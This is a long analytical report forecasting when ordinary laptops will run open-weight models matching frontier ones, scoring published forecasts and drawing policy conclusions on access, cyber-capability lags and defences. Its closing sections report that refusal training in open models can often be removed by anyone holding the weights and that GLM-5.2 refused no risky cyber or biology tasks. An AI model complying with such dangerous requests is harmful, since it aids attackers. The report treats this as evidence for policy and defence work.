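Memory manufacturers expect a longer shortage than TrendForce does (Morales, 2026, *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*). Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Group, which controls SK hynix, said in March that the shortage could last until 2030. Manufacturers know their own order books and construction schedules better than any outside analyst, and a new factory takes years to build. But they also benefit when customers expect memory to stay scarce, because those customers are more willing to sign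 long agreements at high prices. Their dates are probably best read as the latest the shortage is likely to end.

Other forecasts mostly fall in between. The Chinese consultancy Sigmaintell is the most optimistic about supply, expecting the gap to narrow significantly in 2027 and the market to pull back in 2029, according to Chiang (2026), in *Sigmaintell*. Goldman Sachs instead thinks 2027 may be the tightest year for DRAM in fifteen years, and has a more cautious outlook for 2028. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expect the leading manufacturers to cut supply by 30 to 50% for two or three quarters. That is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's forecast of strong output growth, unless the cuts fall mainly on buyers without long-term agreements, who are the ones supplying the consumer market.

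None of these firms has forecast accurately enough to make its exact dates reliable. TrendForce's first forecast for early 2026 was too low by a third or more, and IDC's date slipped by about half a year in five months. The safest conclusion is that consumer memory will not get much cheaper before 2028.

Any fall in memory prices would also start from a very high level. Under TrendForce's lowest estimates for 2027, prices at the end of that year would be about 3.3 times those of late 2025. In the severe slump before last, the contract price of a standard PC memory chip fell 64%, from $8.19 in September 2018 to $2.94 in the summer of 2019. The same percentage fall from the end of 2027 would still leave prices about a fifth higher than in late 2025.

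### Three projections to 2030

The three projections start from the 16 GB laptop described earlier, which has 9 GB free for parameters. They assume that other programs will continue to use 6 GB and the context cache 1 GB, which is slightly optimistic because operating systems tend to grow and long documents need a larger cache. They also assume that the ordinary laptop will have 16 GB until the end of 2028.

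In the flat projection, the ordinary laptop still has 16 GB of memory in 2030, and the cheapest models still have 8 GB. This would happen if the shortage lasts as long as the manufacturers predict, or if laptop makers use cheaper memory to cut prices rather than add capacity.

In the slow projection, 24 GB becomes the ordinary size in 2030. The basic MacBook Air went from 8 GB in April 2016 to 16 GB in October 2024, so doubling took eight and a half years. At the same rate, the 50% increase to 24 GB would take five years, until late 2029, and the shortage will probably delay it a little.

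In the recovery projection, contract prices fall steeply from early 2028, as they did in 2019. Laptop makers move to 24 GB in 2029 and 32 GB in 2030.

Bandwidth depends more on chip generation than on the amount of memory, so it can keep rising in all three. Growth of 10 to 15% a year, a little below the historical rate, would take the basic MacBook Air from 153 GB per second to between 225 and 270 in 2030. Many Windows laptops start lower, at around 90 to 135 GB per second. The last column divides the MacBook Air's bandwidth by the size of the largest dense model that fits.

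| Projection | Memory in 2030 | Usable memory | Left for parameters | Maximum speed with a dense model that fills it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 16 GB | 10 GB | 9 GB | 25 to 30 tokens a second |
| Slow growth | 24 GB | 18 GB | 17 GB | 13 to 16 tokens a second |
| Recovery after 2028 | 32 GB | 26 GB | 25 GB | 9 to 11 tokens a second |

More memory therefore lets a machine run a larger model, but more slowly. A reasoning model that writes 25,000 tokens for one answer would need about 40 minutes at 10 tokens a second, so owners of the 32 GB laptop might often prefer a smaller model or a mixture-of-experts model.

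Slow growth is the most likely of the three scenarios, and recovery is the least likely. A recovery needs both cheap memory and a reason for laptop makers to add more of it. Memory prices collapsed in 2019 and again in 2023, yet the basic MacBook Air stayed at 8 GB throughout. Apple raised it to 16 GB in the same month it released its on-device AI features. If ordinary buyers started asking for local models, laptop makers would have a similar reason to go to 24 or 32 GB once they could afford it.

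## Calculating when commodity machines catch up, and scoring published forecasts

An ordinary laptop catches up when someone publishes a model that is as good as the one on the expensive machine and small enough for the laptop's memory. You can calculate when that should happen from the halving time, the size of the current model and the size that fits on the laptop. For Qwen3.8 27B and a 16 GB laptop, it should happen in 2027, probably around the middle of the year. Several people have published forecasts of similar events, and the dates for some of them have already passed.

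### The date formula

Call the size of today's model file S, the memory the target machine has free for parameters F, and the halving time H. If the file needed for a fixed score shrinks at a steady rate, its size after t months is:

size needed = S × 2^(−t ÷ H)

The model fits once this size has fallen to F. Solving for t gives the wait:

months to wait = H × log₂(S ÷ F)

The logarithm counts how many times the file size has to halve. Qwen3.6 27B, for example, takes up 15 GB at about 4 bits per parameter. If a 16 GB laptop has 8 GB free, the file has to shrink by a factor of 1.875, which is 0.91 halvings. At 3.5 months per halving, that takes 3.2 months.

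The 8 GB is less than the 9 GB used so far because it leaves 2 GB for the context cache instead of 1 GB, which suits reasoning models that write long answers. A laptop with 8 GB of memory has about 3 GB free if its owner keeps few other programs open.

Each wait in the table starts at the model's release. Alibaba released Qwen3.6 27B on 22 April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 27B*. DeepSeek V4 Flash came out two days later and Qwen3.8 27B in mid-August. The halving times are the Densing Law's 3.5 months, the central and slow values estimated earlier (4.5 and 8 months), and 12 months as a pessimistic case.

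| Model to match | Laptop | 3.5 months | 4.5 months | 8 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B (15 GB) | 16 GB | 3 (July 2026) | 4 (August 2026) | 7 (November 2026) | 11 (March 2027) |
| Qwen3.6 27B (15 GB) | 8 GB | 8 (December 2026) | 10 (March 2027) | 19 (November 2027) | 28 (August 2028) |
| Qwen3.8 27B (17 GB) | 16 GB | 4 (December 2026) | 5 (January 2027) | 9 (May 2027) | 13 (September 2027) |
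| Qwen3.8 27B (17 GB) | 8 GB | 9 (May 2027) | 11 (July 2027) | 20 (April 2028) | 30 (February 2029) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (80.8 GB) | 16 GB | 12 (April 2027) | 15 (July 2027) | 27 (July 2028) | 40 (August 2029) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (80.8 GB) | 8 GB | 17 (September 2027) | 21 (February 2028) | 38 (June 2029) | 57 (January 2031) |

The formula assumes that S is the smallest file with the target score. DeepSeek V4 Flash doesn't meet this assumption, because the far smaller Qwen3.6 27B scored within a point of it. The Qwen rows are therefore the ones to use for that score.

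The DeepSeek rows apply only to abilities that need the larger model. The clearest case is factual recall, and the memory needed for it shrinks far more slowly than the rate used in the table. Li's central estimate was almost three years per halving, so the 3.3 halvings from 80.8 GB to 8 GB would take about ten years.

The formula also assumes that the small model uses as many bits per parameter as the large one. The home build of DeepSeek V4 Flash averages less than 2.5 bits, which hurts the quality of small models badly. At 4.5 bits, a replacement could fit about 14 billion parameters in 8 GB, a twentieth of DeepSeek's 284 billion. Shrinking to that size takes 4.3 halvings instead of 3.3, so the wait would be 15 to 52 months instead of 12 to 40. The Qwen rows don't have this problem because their files already use 4 to 5 bits.

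The curve is smooth, but developers release models in batches, a few times a year. The Institute of Foundation Models, for instance, released all six K2 Horizon models, from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters, on 3 September 2026 (MBZUAI, 2026). A date from the formula is therefore the middle of a window several months wide. A matching model that fits a laptop could arrive a month early if a developer happens to release one of the right size, or four months late if nobody does.

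The formula also assumes that models with equal scores are equally capable, which the comparison of Qwen3.8 27B with GLM-5.2 showed to be only partly true. It assumes too that a model of 5 or 10 billion parameters can keep shrinking as fast as one of 30 billion. The evidence for that is limited, because the larger model in most of the measured pairs has at least 27 billion parameters.

### Checking the dates that have arrived

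By early December 2026, three of the four dates for Qwen3.6 27B on a 16 GB laptop had passed. Checking whether they were met requires converting scores, because this autumn's small models have no score on version 4.0 of the index, and Qwen3.6 27B no longer appears among the leading small models on the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis uses to compare models released years apart.

Two other models have scores on both version 4.0 and the Progress Index. In early December, Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)* gave Gemma 4 31B 253 points on the Progress Index and Qwen3.6 35B A3B 260. They had scored 39 and 43 on version 4.0. Four points on version 4.0 are therefore worth about seven on the Progress Index, so Qwen3.6 27B, which scored 46 on version 4.0, would get about 265.

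The closest model that a 16 GB laptop can hold is MiniCPM5-15B, which has 264 points. It comes from OpenBMB, which also made MiniCPM-3-4B, the model that set a density record in the Densing Law paper. At about 4.3 bits per parameter, like the Qwen file, it would take up 8.1 GB. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 billion active parameters, so the laptop would read about 1.5 GB per token and run it quickly.

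MiniCPM5-15B was not yet on the firm's list on 20 November, so the match, if it is one, came about seven months after Qwen3.6 27B. That implies a halving time of about eight months, at the slow end of the range. The one-point difference is negligible, but the figure of 265 is extrapolated from two models and could be off by several points.

The result is more encouraging for Gemma 4 31B. Google released it on 2 April 2026, and its 4-bit file is 17 GB. At 4.5 months per halving, an 8 GB file should have matched it by the end of August. K2 Horizon 7B, which scored 256 points to Gemma's 253, came out on 3 September.

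K2 is also well under 8 GB, though it is larger than its name suggests. vLLM's *K2-Horizon-7B* reports 9 billion stored parameters, including the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token. At 5 bits per parameter, the file is 5.6 GB. The drop from Gemma's 30.7 billion parameters to K2's 9 billion in five months implies a halving time of 2.8 months.

The K2 result is less trustworthy for two reasons. First, its score is unstable. On 20 November, Artificial Analysis gave K2 Horizon 7B 263 points, two more than Qwen3.6 35B A3B. About two weeks later it had 256, four fewer than the Qwen model, whose score had moved by one point. The estimate that a 16 GB laptop trails the frontier by 13 to 16 months relied on that near-tie, but it still holds because MiniCPM5-15B now scores above the Qwen model. Second, home users would run a compressed version of K2, and the notes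 to Hugging Face's *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF* warn that nobody has rigorously benchmarked the compressed versions. The file's label also suggests that it is an early training checkpoint, not a finished model.

The 8 GB laptop is about to miss the first catch-up date calculated for it. At the Densing Law's rate, a model in a 3 GB file should match Qwen3.6 27B by late December 2026. The best model of that size, K2 Horizon 3.7B, scored 242 points in Artificial Analysis' list of tiny models, about 23 points short of Qwen3.6 27B, and the next best scored 221.

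Commodity machines will probably also miss the first date forecast for matching Qwen3.8 27B, the stand-in for the best model on a high-end machine. The Densing Law's rate puts a match on a 16 GB laptop in the second week of December, and MiniCPM5-15B is still about 35 points behind. The smallest model at Qwen3.8's level hasn't become much smaller either. Two new models, Alibaba's Qwen4 35B A3B and Inkling 2 Mini from the American company Thinking Machines, now lead the small models with 300 points each, slightly ahead of Qwen3.8 27B. Inkling 2 Mini came out more than three months after Qwen3.8 27B and has 26 billion parameters, only one billion fewer.

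Inkling's design could still matter for laptops. Artificial Analysis (2026) describes it as a looped transformer, a model that passes the text through the same layers several times. Reusing layers gets more out of each stored parameter but requires more computation and more memory reads per token. That could be a good trade on a 16 GB laptop, where memory capacity is the main limit. However, Inkling itself is too large to fit, even though it has only 5.4 billion active parameters.

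How soon a laptop model closes the 35-point gap depends on whether laptop models improve in a jump or gradually. The best model for a 32 GB card went from about 265 points in April to about 300 in August, so a jump of this size has happened recently. But the best model for a 16 GB laptop gained only eight points between early September and late November, and at that pace closing the gap would take about another year.

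A 16 GB laptop will therefore probably be able to run a model that matches Qwen3.8 27B around the middle of 2027, between the May and September dates in the table. January is possible but would need a surprise release within weeks. An 8 GB laptop will most likely be able to do so in early 2028. These dates are for equal scores on a combined index, and a laptop model with an equal score will still have less factual knowledge.

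### What extra memory would change

If the laptop's free memory also grows, the model and the memory meet somewhere in between. With M as the time free memory takes to double, the formula becomes:

months to wait = log₂(S ÷ F) ÷ (1 ÷ H + 1 ÷ M)

Free memory grows faster than total memory because the operating system and other programs take up a roughly fixed amount. Going from 16 GB to 32 GB would triple the free memory in this example, from 8 GB to 24 GB. If the basic MacBook Air's memory takes eight and a half years to double again, as it did last time, free memory will double about every 64 months.

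At a halving time of 4.5 months, memory growth at that rate would shorten the wait for DeepSeek V4 Flash from 15 months to 14. At a halving time of 12 months, it would shorten the wait from 40 months to about 34. So memory growth makes much difference only if models shrink slowly.

Memory sizes increase in steps, and the next step will probably come too late to affect most of the table. If 24 GB becomes the ordinary size in 2029 or 2030, none of the Qwen dates will change, because they all fall before then. The only date for a 16 GB laptop that could change is August 2029, for DeepSeek V4 Flash at 12 months per halving. A 24 GB laptop has 16 GB free and needs one fewer halving, so it could run a matching model a year earlier.

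A buyer can run a model before the average laptop can by choosing a machine with more memory. A 24 GB machine bought today can hold Qwen3.6 27B, or the 17 GB copy of Qwen3.8 27B with a short context. Replacing an 8 GB laptop with a 16 GB one raises free memory from 3 GB to 8 GB, which is equivalent to 1.4 halvings, or about six months of progress at the central rate.

Manufacturers could instead respond to high memory prices by selling more 8 GB laptops, as Apple did with the MacBook Neo. The 8 GB rows would then apply to more of the new machines, and the wait for Qwen3.8 27B would be 5 to 17 months longer.

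### Forecasts that have come due

Epoch AI published its graphics-card study in August 2025 under the title *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year*. The study used past data, but its title also works as a forecast, and it has held. GPT-5 was the frontier model in August 2025. A year later, a 32 GB card could run Qwen3.8 27B, which was about as good as GPT-5.4, released seven months after GPT-5.

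Osman's forecast also came true, about sixteen months early. At the AI Engineer World's Fair in mid-2026, he predicted that one RTX 5090 with 32 GB would run a model of GLM-5.2's class within roughly 18 months, by late 2027. He called the estimate conservative and based it on the Densing Law.

Osman's 18-month forecast was conservative by this formula. At 4 bits, GLM-5.2 takes up about 370 GB. If the card has 28 GB free, that size has to halve 3.7 times, which takes 13 months at the law's rate. Osman's 18 months imply 4.8 months per halving. That is close to the pace in his own example, in which a 27B Qwen model overtook the 405B version of Llama 3 after about 21 months, a 15-fold reduction at one halving every 5.4 months.

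Then Qwen3.8 27B came within a point of GLM-5.2 on the index in August, about two months after GLM-5.2's release. The forecast was so far off because GLM-5.2 was very large for its score, the same problem that distorts the DeepSeek rows above. Osman started from the wrong file, which no reasonable halving time could have corrected.

How fully the forecast came true depends on what "GLM-5.2 class" means, and Osman gave no test for it. A 32 GB card now runs a model of that class for agents, coding and work with documents, but GLM-5.2 still leads clearly on factual recall and research-level physics. A critic could reasonably call the forecast only half met.

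He also described an earlier success. In December 2025, he had predicted that a single RTX PRO 6000, Nvidia's 96 GB workstation card, would run a model as good as Claude Opus 4.5, and he said this had happened by March 2026. This claim is harder to check because he named no benchmark for the comparison.

The forecast with the most exact date has failed. In mid-2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) plotted how many months the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models on the Intelligence Index. The gap had been shrinking since about summer 2024, and a straight line through it reached zero on 3 December 2026. That date has passed, and the best open-weight models are still some months behind.

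Dborin, a founder of the model-hosting company Doubleword, was only half serious about the date, and the same article contains the evidence against it. He repeated the calculation for 18 benchmarks. Open-weight models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two on coding, but the gap had grown moderately on most of the other benchmarks. The average gap across all 18 was almost flat, at just under five months.

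Coding was therefore responsible for much of the trend on the combined index. Once open-weight models had nearly caught up in coding, little remained to drive the trend. A straight line doesn't account for this and would predict a negative gap in 2027.

As yaroslavvb notes, a gap in months shows how long ago a closed model reached the same score, not the distance to the best closed model. In June, GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind by this measure, but Claude Fable 5, the best closed model, scored nine points higher. The gap can reach zero only if an open-weight model becomes the best model in the world, because it would have to be the first model of any kind to reach its score.

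Open-weight models came close to the leading closed model in July, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57 points on version 4.1 of the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 60 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By September, two newer closed models led version 4.3 with 53 points (Artificial Analysis), while the best open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, had 44, according to the newsletter The Code.

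Part of that change came from the test itself. Neither model changed between July and September, but Fable 5's lead over Kimi K3 grew from three points to six because version 4.3 included harder tests. Gaps in points therefore can't show whether open-weight models are catching up. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months for 2026, which equals eight points on its Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

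### The forecast of an index score of 75

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* forecasts a score of roughly 75 for a 128 GB MacBook Pro by May 2027. The forecast extends the rise from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, a doubling every 10.7 months.

Neither exponential nor linear growth produces the forecast of 75. Doubling every 10.7 months would multiply the score by 2.18 in twelve months, taking it from 47 to 102. That is impossible because the index is a weighted average of tests that each run from 0 to 100. A straight line through the same two points would reach about 65.

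The deeper problem is that doubling a score has no fixed meaning, because the ratio between two models' scores depends on which tests the index includes. Suppose an index averages an easy test and a hard one. Model A gets 40% on the easy test and 0% on the hard one, and model B gets 80% and 20%. Their averages are 20% and 50%, so B seems two and a half times as good. If the publisher replaces the easy test with another hard one, A might average 0% and B 20%, and the ratio would be undefined even though neither model has changed.

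Real index scores behave the same way. Qwen3.6 35B A3B scored 43 on version 4.0, but Doubleword's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* gives it 18.2 on version 4.3. Qwen3.8 27B scored 34 on version 4.3.2, which differs from 4.3 only in details of grading, so it looks almost twice as good as the older model. On the Progress Index in November, it scored only 16% higher, with 303 points to the older model's 261. The ratio depends on where each scale puts its zero, and none of these scales has a natural zero.

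To compare models across versions of the leaderboard, the blogger datamager collected old copies from the Internet Archive and placed every model on one scale using item response theory, the method behind the Progress Index. On this scale GPT-4 Turbo scores 530, o1 is set at 1200, and the frontier was at 1900 in mid-2026.

Differences on such a scale are meaningful because a gain of a given size multiplies a model's odds of solving a particular question by the same factor, whether the model started low or high. Growth should therefore be expressed in points per year, which datamager estimates at between 302 and 519. Ratios between scores are meaningless because another author could have set o1 at 200 or 5,000.

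The forecast of 75 can't be checked because the index has changed versions. The article's author, who scored every model on version 4.0, warned in May that Artificial Analysis would probably change the index before May 2027, and it did so the following month. The version history in Artificial Analysis' description of its methods shows several more changes since. Of the ten tests in version 4.0, Artificial Analysis has dropped seven or replaced them with different tests, and has replaced the other three with newer editions.

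Tests are dropped or replaced sooner than people expect. In the summer of 2026, datamager predicted that models would outgrow Terminal-Bench 2.1 in about October, AA-LCR and CritPt in early 2027, and SciCode after 2028. Artificial Analysis replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 in September and removed or replaced the other three in October. A forecast that runs for a year or more therefore has to name a model to match, because a particular version of a test may be dropped without a replacement.

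A forecast of 75 is not absurd when translated into such a target. On version 4.0, the frontier reached 60 in late April 2026 and was rising by a little over two points a month. At that rate, it would have reached 75 in about November. Home machines have usually followed about half a year later, which gives May 2027. The forecast therefore means that by May 2027 a 128 GB laptop will run a model as good as the frontier of November 2026.

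That would require the half-year lag to hold, and the latest releases suggest that it is getting longer. Qwen4 35B A3B, added to the Progress Index between 20 November and early December, is only about as good as the frontier of March, eight or nine months earlier. A dense Qwen4 could do better, because in the two previous generations the 35B mixture-of-experts model scored three to five points below its dense 27B sibling. The open-weight models closest to the frontier are too large for a laptop, and the best of them has 2.8 trillion parameters. The forecast is more likely to miss than hit, but nobody will be able to show that it missed using the score it names.

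### When a laptop will match Claude Fable 5

The longest-range forecasts concern Claude Fable 5, the closed model that led the index in June 2026. Pateder, in *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, predicts that a model of its level will run on an ordinary MacBook Air by about the start of 2029. (Mythos is a more tightly restricted Anthropic model.)

Pateder extends trends in scores on version 4 of the Intelligence Index. He draws one line for the frontier, one for the best open-weight models, which he assumes are about four months behind, and one for models that fit on an average laptop. He then finds when the laptop line reaches a given frontier model's score for several amounts of memory, with machines costing from about $1,000 for the smallest to about $5,000 for the largest. These dates are for matching benchmark scores. He expects matching performance on real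 work to take another 6 to 12 months, which would mean mid-2029 to the start of 2030 for the average laptop.

He doesn't account for improvements in laptops, and gives this as one reason the dates are conservative. The memory shortage weakens that argument, since the ordinary laptop will probably still have 16 GB at the end of 2028, and the machines he priced in mid-2026 have become more expensive. His other reason, that model progress has been speeding up, is better supported.

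solresol reached a similar date in July 2026 by adding up delays. He allows 4 to 8 months for a frontier ability to reach open-weight models, another 10 to 20 for it to reach a home graphics card, and 12 more for an ordinary office computer. The total is 26 to 40 months, and he expects office computers to match Fable 5 between September and November 2029, near the top of that range.

His second step seems to overestimate the lag. It puts home graphics cards 14 to 28 months behind the frontier, but the measured lag is five to nine months. He cites Gemma 4 31B clearly beating GPT-4o, but that shows only that the lag is shorter than the time between the two models' releases. He warns that his forecasts have consistently been too conservative, and this one seems to be too.

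Both forecasts fall between the results of two calculations from this report's figures. The first adds the present lag of a 16 GB laptop, 13 to 16 months, to Fable 5's release in June 2026. The second uses the date formula, which needs an open-weight model of Fable 5's level as a starting point. Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably one, because Fable 5 led GLM-5.3 by six points on version 4.3, and Artificial Analysis puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 15 points above GLM-5.3 on version 5.0.2. With 2.8 trillion parameters, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 1,400 GB at 4 bits, and that size has to halve 7.5 times to fit in 8 GB. The dates below count from late November 2026, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was already on the list.

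| Method | Fable 5's level on a 16 GB laptop or office computer |
|---|---|
| Present lag of a 16 GB laptop | July to October 2027 |
| Pateder, extending index trends | by about the start of 2029 |
| solresol, adding up delays | September to November 2029 |
| Formula, 3.5 months per halving | January 2029 |
| Formula, 4.5 months per halving | September 2029 |
| Formula, 8 months per halving | November 2031 |

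The formula's dates are probably too late, for the same reason Osman's forecast was wrong. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model at this level, and the first model to reach a given level tends to be much larger than necessary. If a model the size of GLM-5.2 reached the same level early in 2027, its file size would have to halve 5.5 times instead of 7.5, and the central date would move to early 2029. If a model with 100 billion parameters did, its file size would have to halve 2.6 times, which would take about a year.

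The date based on the lag is probably too early, because it assumes that small models will follow this year's frontier as closely as they followed last year's. Recent frontier gains include long tasks with tools, and small models still fail almost all the hardest of these, as Qwen3.8 27B did on Terminal-Bench 4.1. 2028 is therefore a better guess than either end of the table. If that is right, Pateder's forecast would be slightly cautious on benchmarks and about right for real work.

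Scoring these forecasts in 2029 will require results for Fable 5 and the laptop models on the same tests, which may be hard to get. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and already has no total on version 5 of the index. Anyone can run missing tests later on an open-weight model, but Fable 5 runs only on servers that Anthropic controls, and nobody will be able to test it again if the company retires it. The single scales of Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis and datamager reduce the problem because they can link models through shared older tests, but an estimate based on a few old tests will be less certain than a direct comparison.

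## Using the forecasts to judge limits on access to AI

The date when a model will fit on a home machine matters for policy because nobody can take back a model once its parameters are public. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, close accounts, tighten safeguards and withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options when it publishes the parameters, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute. Users can then remove the safeguards, copy the files and run them on private machines.

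Even after a very large model is published, cloud companies can limit who uses it. GLM-5.2 needs a server, which most people would have to rent, so a cloud company could vet its customers and cut some of them off. This stops working once a model of the same ability fits on a home machine. For work with tools, Qwen3.8 27B matched GLM-5.2 in August 2026 on a 32 GB graphics card, and ordinary laptops should be able to run a model that capable around the middle of 2027.

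Based on its graphics-card study, Epoch AI expects any frontier capability to become widely available and unrestricted in less than a year, which complicates regulation. The timing has held for general ability on a high-end card, but "widely" is too strong because ordinary laptops trail by more than a year. The forecast also may not hold for every capability, because the study used general tests, and a particular dangerous ability could spread faster or slower than the average.

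### Two accounts of how capabilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from what a developer gets for each dollar spent on training:

performance = f_a(f_h(dollars spent))

Here f_h converts dollars into arithmetic operations and improves as chips get cheaper, while f_a converts operations into performance and improves with better algorithms. Together, these improvements can quickly lower the cost of reaching a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

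These improvements have two effects. The access effect is that reaching an old level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys more performance, so the largest developers reach new levels first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a model with a certain capability costs $100 million and that efficiency rises tenfold every two years. After four years, a developer with $1 million can train a model with that capability, and one that still spends $100 million gets a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start.

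Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities will usually appear first at a few large companies and then spread. The leaders keep their advantage unless performance hits a ceiling, as it did for programs that read handwritten digits, whose accuracy passed 99% in the early 2000s.

Pilz and colleagues' basic model assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves. Home users download models instead, so once a single company publishes a model, they can get it without waiting years for training costs to fall. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of spread is immediate and irreversible.

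Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, are more doubtful that the leaders' advantage lasts. They use a standard formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

loss = 1070 × (training compute)^(−0.155) + 1.7

No developer can get the loss below 1.7, and each further reduction towards it takes much more compute. The "meek" developer has a fixed budget but benefits from cheaper chips (1.4 times a year) and better algorithms (2.8 times), so its effective compute grows about 3.9-fold a year. The leading developer also multiplies its spending by 3.6 each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. With these numbers, the gap in loss peaks after about 3.3 years and falls to less than half its peak by the tenth year. With an older version of the formula, the gap peaks at about ten years.

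In the paper's calculations, people who only run models catch up faster. If running costs fall tenfold, a user with a fixed budget can run a model ten times larger, which would have taken about a hundred times more compute to train. The data fit this for models at a fixed price. For models grouped by parameter count, the gap seemed constant or growing, though the data were inconclusive. Home machines have fixed memory, so the comparison by parameter count suits them better.

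The two papers agree that old capabilities spread and that large companies get new ones first, but they disagree about how much that lead matters later. Pilz and colleagues treat a performance ceiling as a special case, while *Meek Models* treats diminishing returns as the normal case.

Thompson's group has since narrowed the disagreement. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score. On a measure with no upper limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

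The same models can therefore get closer on one measure while moving further apart on another. Suppose a small model fails at 1% of steps and a large one at 0.1%. The small model has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps in a row, and the large one has the same chance of completing about 693. If both failure rates fall tenfold, the gap in success per step shrinks from 0.9 percentage points to 0.09, but the gap in task length grows from about 620 steps to about 6,200.

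Policymakers can therefore ask whether a harm requires a fixed level of ability or depends on being ahead of others. Helping a novice through a dangerous procedure requires a fixed level, so Fogelson and colleagues expect many small developers to reach it eventually. The number of targets an attacker can hit and the ability to outwit an active defender have no obvious limit, so the owners of the largest data centres may keep their lead in those areas.

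### The lag in cyber ability

Computer security is the sensitive field with the best measurements. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put open-weight models 6 to 7 months behind closed ones. The best open model was GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August.

Other estimates are similar. AISI gave models 70 short security tasks and had them attempt long, multi-step attacks on simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier, and on the long ones, about as well as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also found a four-month gap for GLM-5.2. Lyptus Research put open models 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months,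 safety researchers find*.

These figures could be too low. According to *How far behind are open models*, a forum analysis, the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show. AISI's result is less exposed to this problem because AISI built its own tests, but its simulated networks had no active defenders.

No comparable study covers models that fit on home machines, but the general lags allow a rough estimate. Open-weight models of any size trail the frontier by about four months in general ability, a 32 GB card by five to nine, and a 16 GB laptop by 13 to 16. Subtracting four months gives the extra delay for each machine, which can be added to Epoch's cyber figure:

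| Where the model runs | Extra delay | Estimated lag in cyber ability |
|---|---|---|
| Server | none | 6 to 7 months |
| 32 GB graphics card | 1 to 5 months | 7 to 12 months |
| 16 GB laptop | 9 to 12 months | 15 to 19 months |

The extra delays could be up to two months too long. For its four-month figure, Epoch AI counts an open model as matching a closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. Epoch AI calculates that the general gap would be six months if the open model had to score strictly higher.

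How soon a dangerous ability reaches home machines depends on the kind of task. Security work draws heavily on coding and tool use, where small models have caught up quickly. Small models are much weaker at recalling obscure facts, so dangerous abilities that depend on specialist knowledge should take longer to arrive.

Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, are a test of the estimate. AISI describes their improvement in cyber ability as among the largest it has seen. Adding the lags to April suggests that home models will match them between November 2026 and April 2027 on the graphics card, and between July and November 2027 on the laptop. The later dates are more likely, because the early end of the first range has already passed and the best home models still match only the March frontier in general ability. AISI also warns that its results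 do not show whether open models will repeat the April jump.

### Preparing defences during the lag

The lag gives defenders time to act before an ability spreads. Pilz and colleagues propose that the largest developers test new models for dangerous abilities, tell governments what they find, and use their stronger models to fix software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. Where software fixes cannot help, governments can control physical supplies, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

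This approach suits computer security because defenders can fix a flaw once they know about it. But the fix has to reach users, and Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. Companies therefore need to both find flaws sooner and deliver fixes faster. In other fields, such as biology, attackers may have a lasting advantage, and a better model would not be enough to protect people.

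In June, leaders from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI was months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, but infighting in Washington and confusion about how to measure the risk were slowing preparations (Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026)).

Developers can lengthen the interval by delaying publication. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. During that time, vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Two weeks is short compared with a lag of six months or more, but early access could help the partners fix the most serious flaws.

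Gundlach and colleagues call the interval a "governance window", in which regulators have only a few large companies to deal with, but they warn that it also lets small groups accumulate power.

### Safeguards built into open weights

Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests before they publish it, but the evidence so far suggests that this offers little protection. AISI reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models, and that anyone with the parameters can often reverse refusal training easily. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky cyber and biology tasks set by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) calls the model's performance on safeguards and security mixed.

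These results show that Z.ai did not build in strong refusals, but strong ones may still be possible. AISI thinks that combining several measures in training, auditing and access could meaningfully reduce the risk, though none guarantees safety. The limits on how much small models can memorize could help. If a developer leaves dangerous specialist material out of the training text, a small model has little chance of recalling it, although a user could still supply the material in a prompt. Leaving material out would work less well for cybersecurity, because the skills that help an attacker are largely the ones that make a model useful to programmers.

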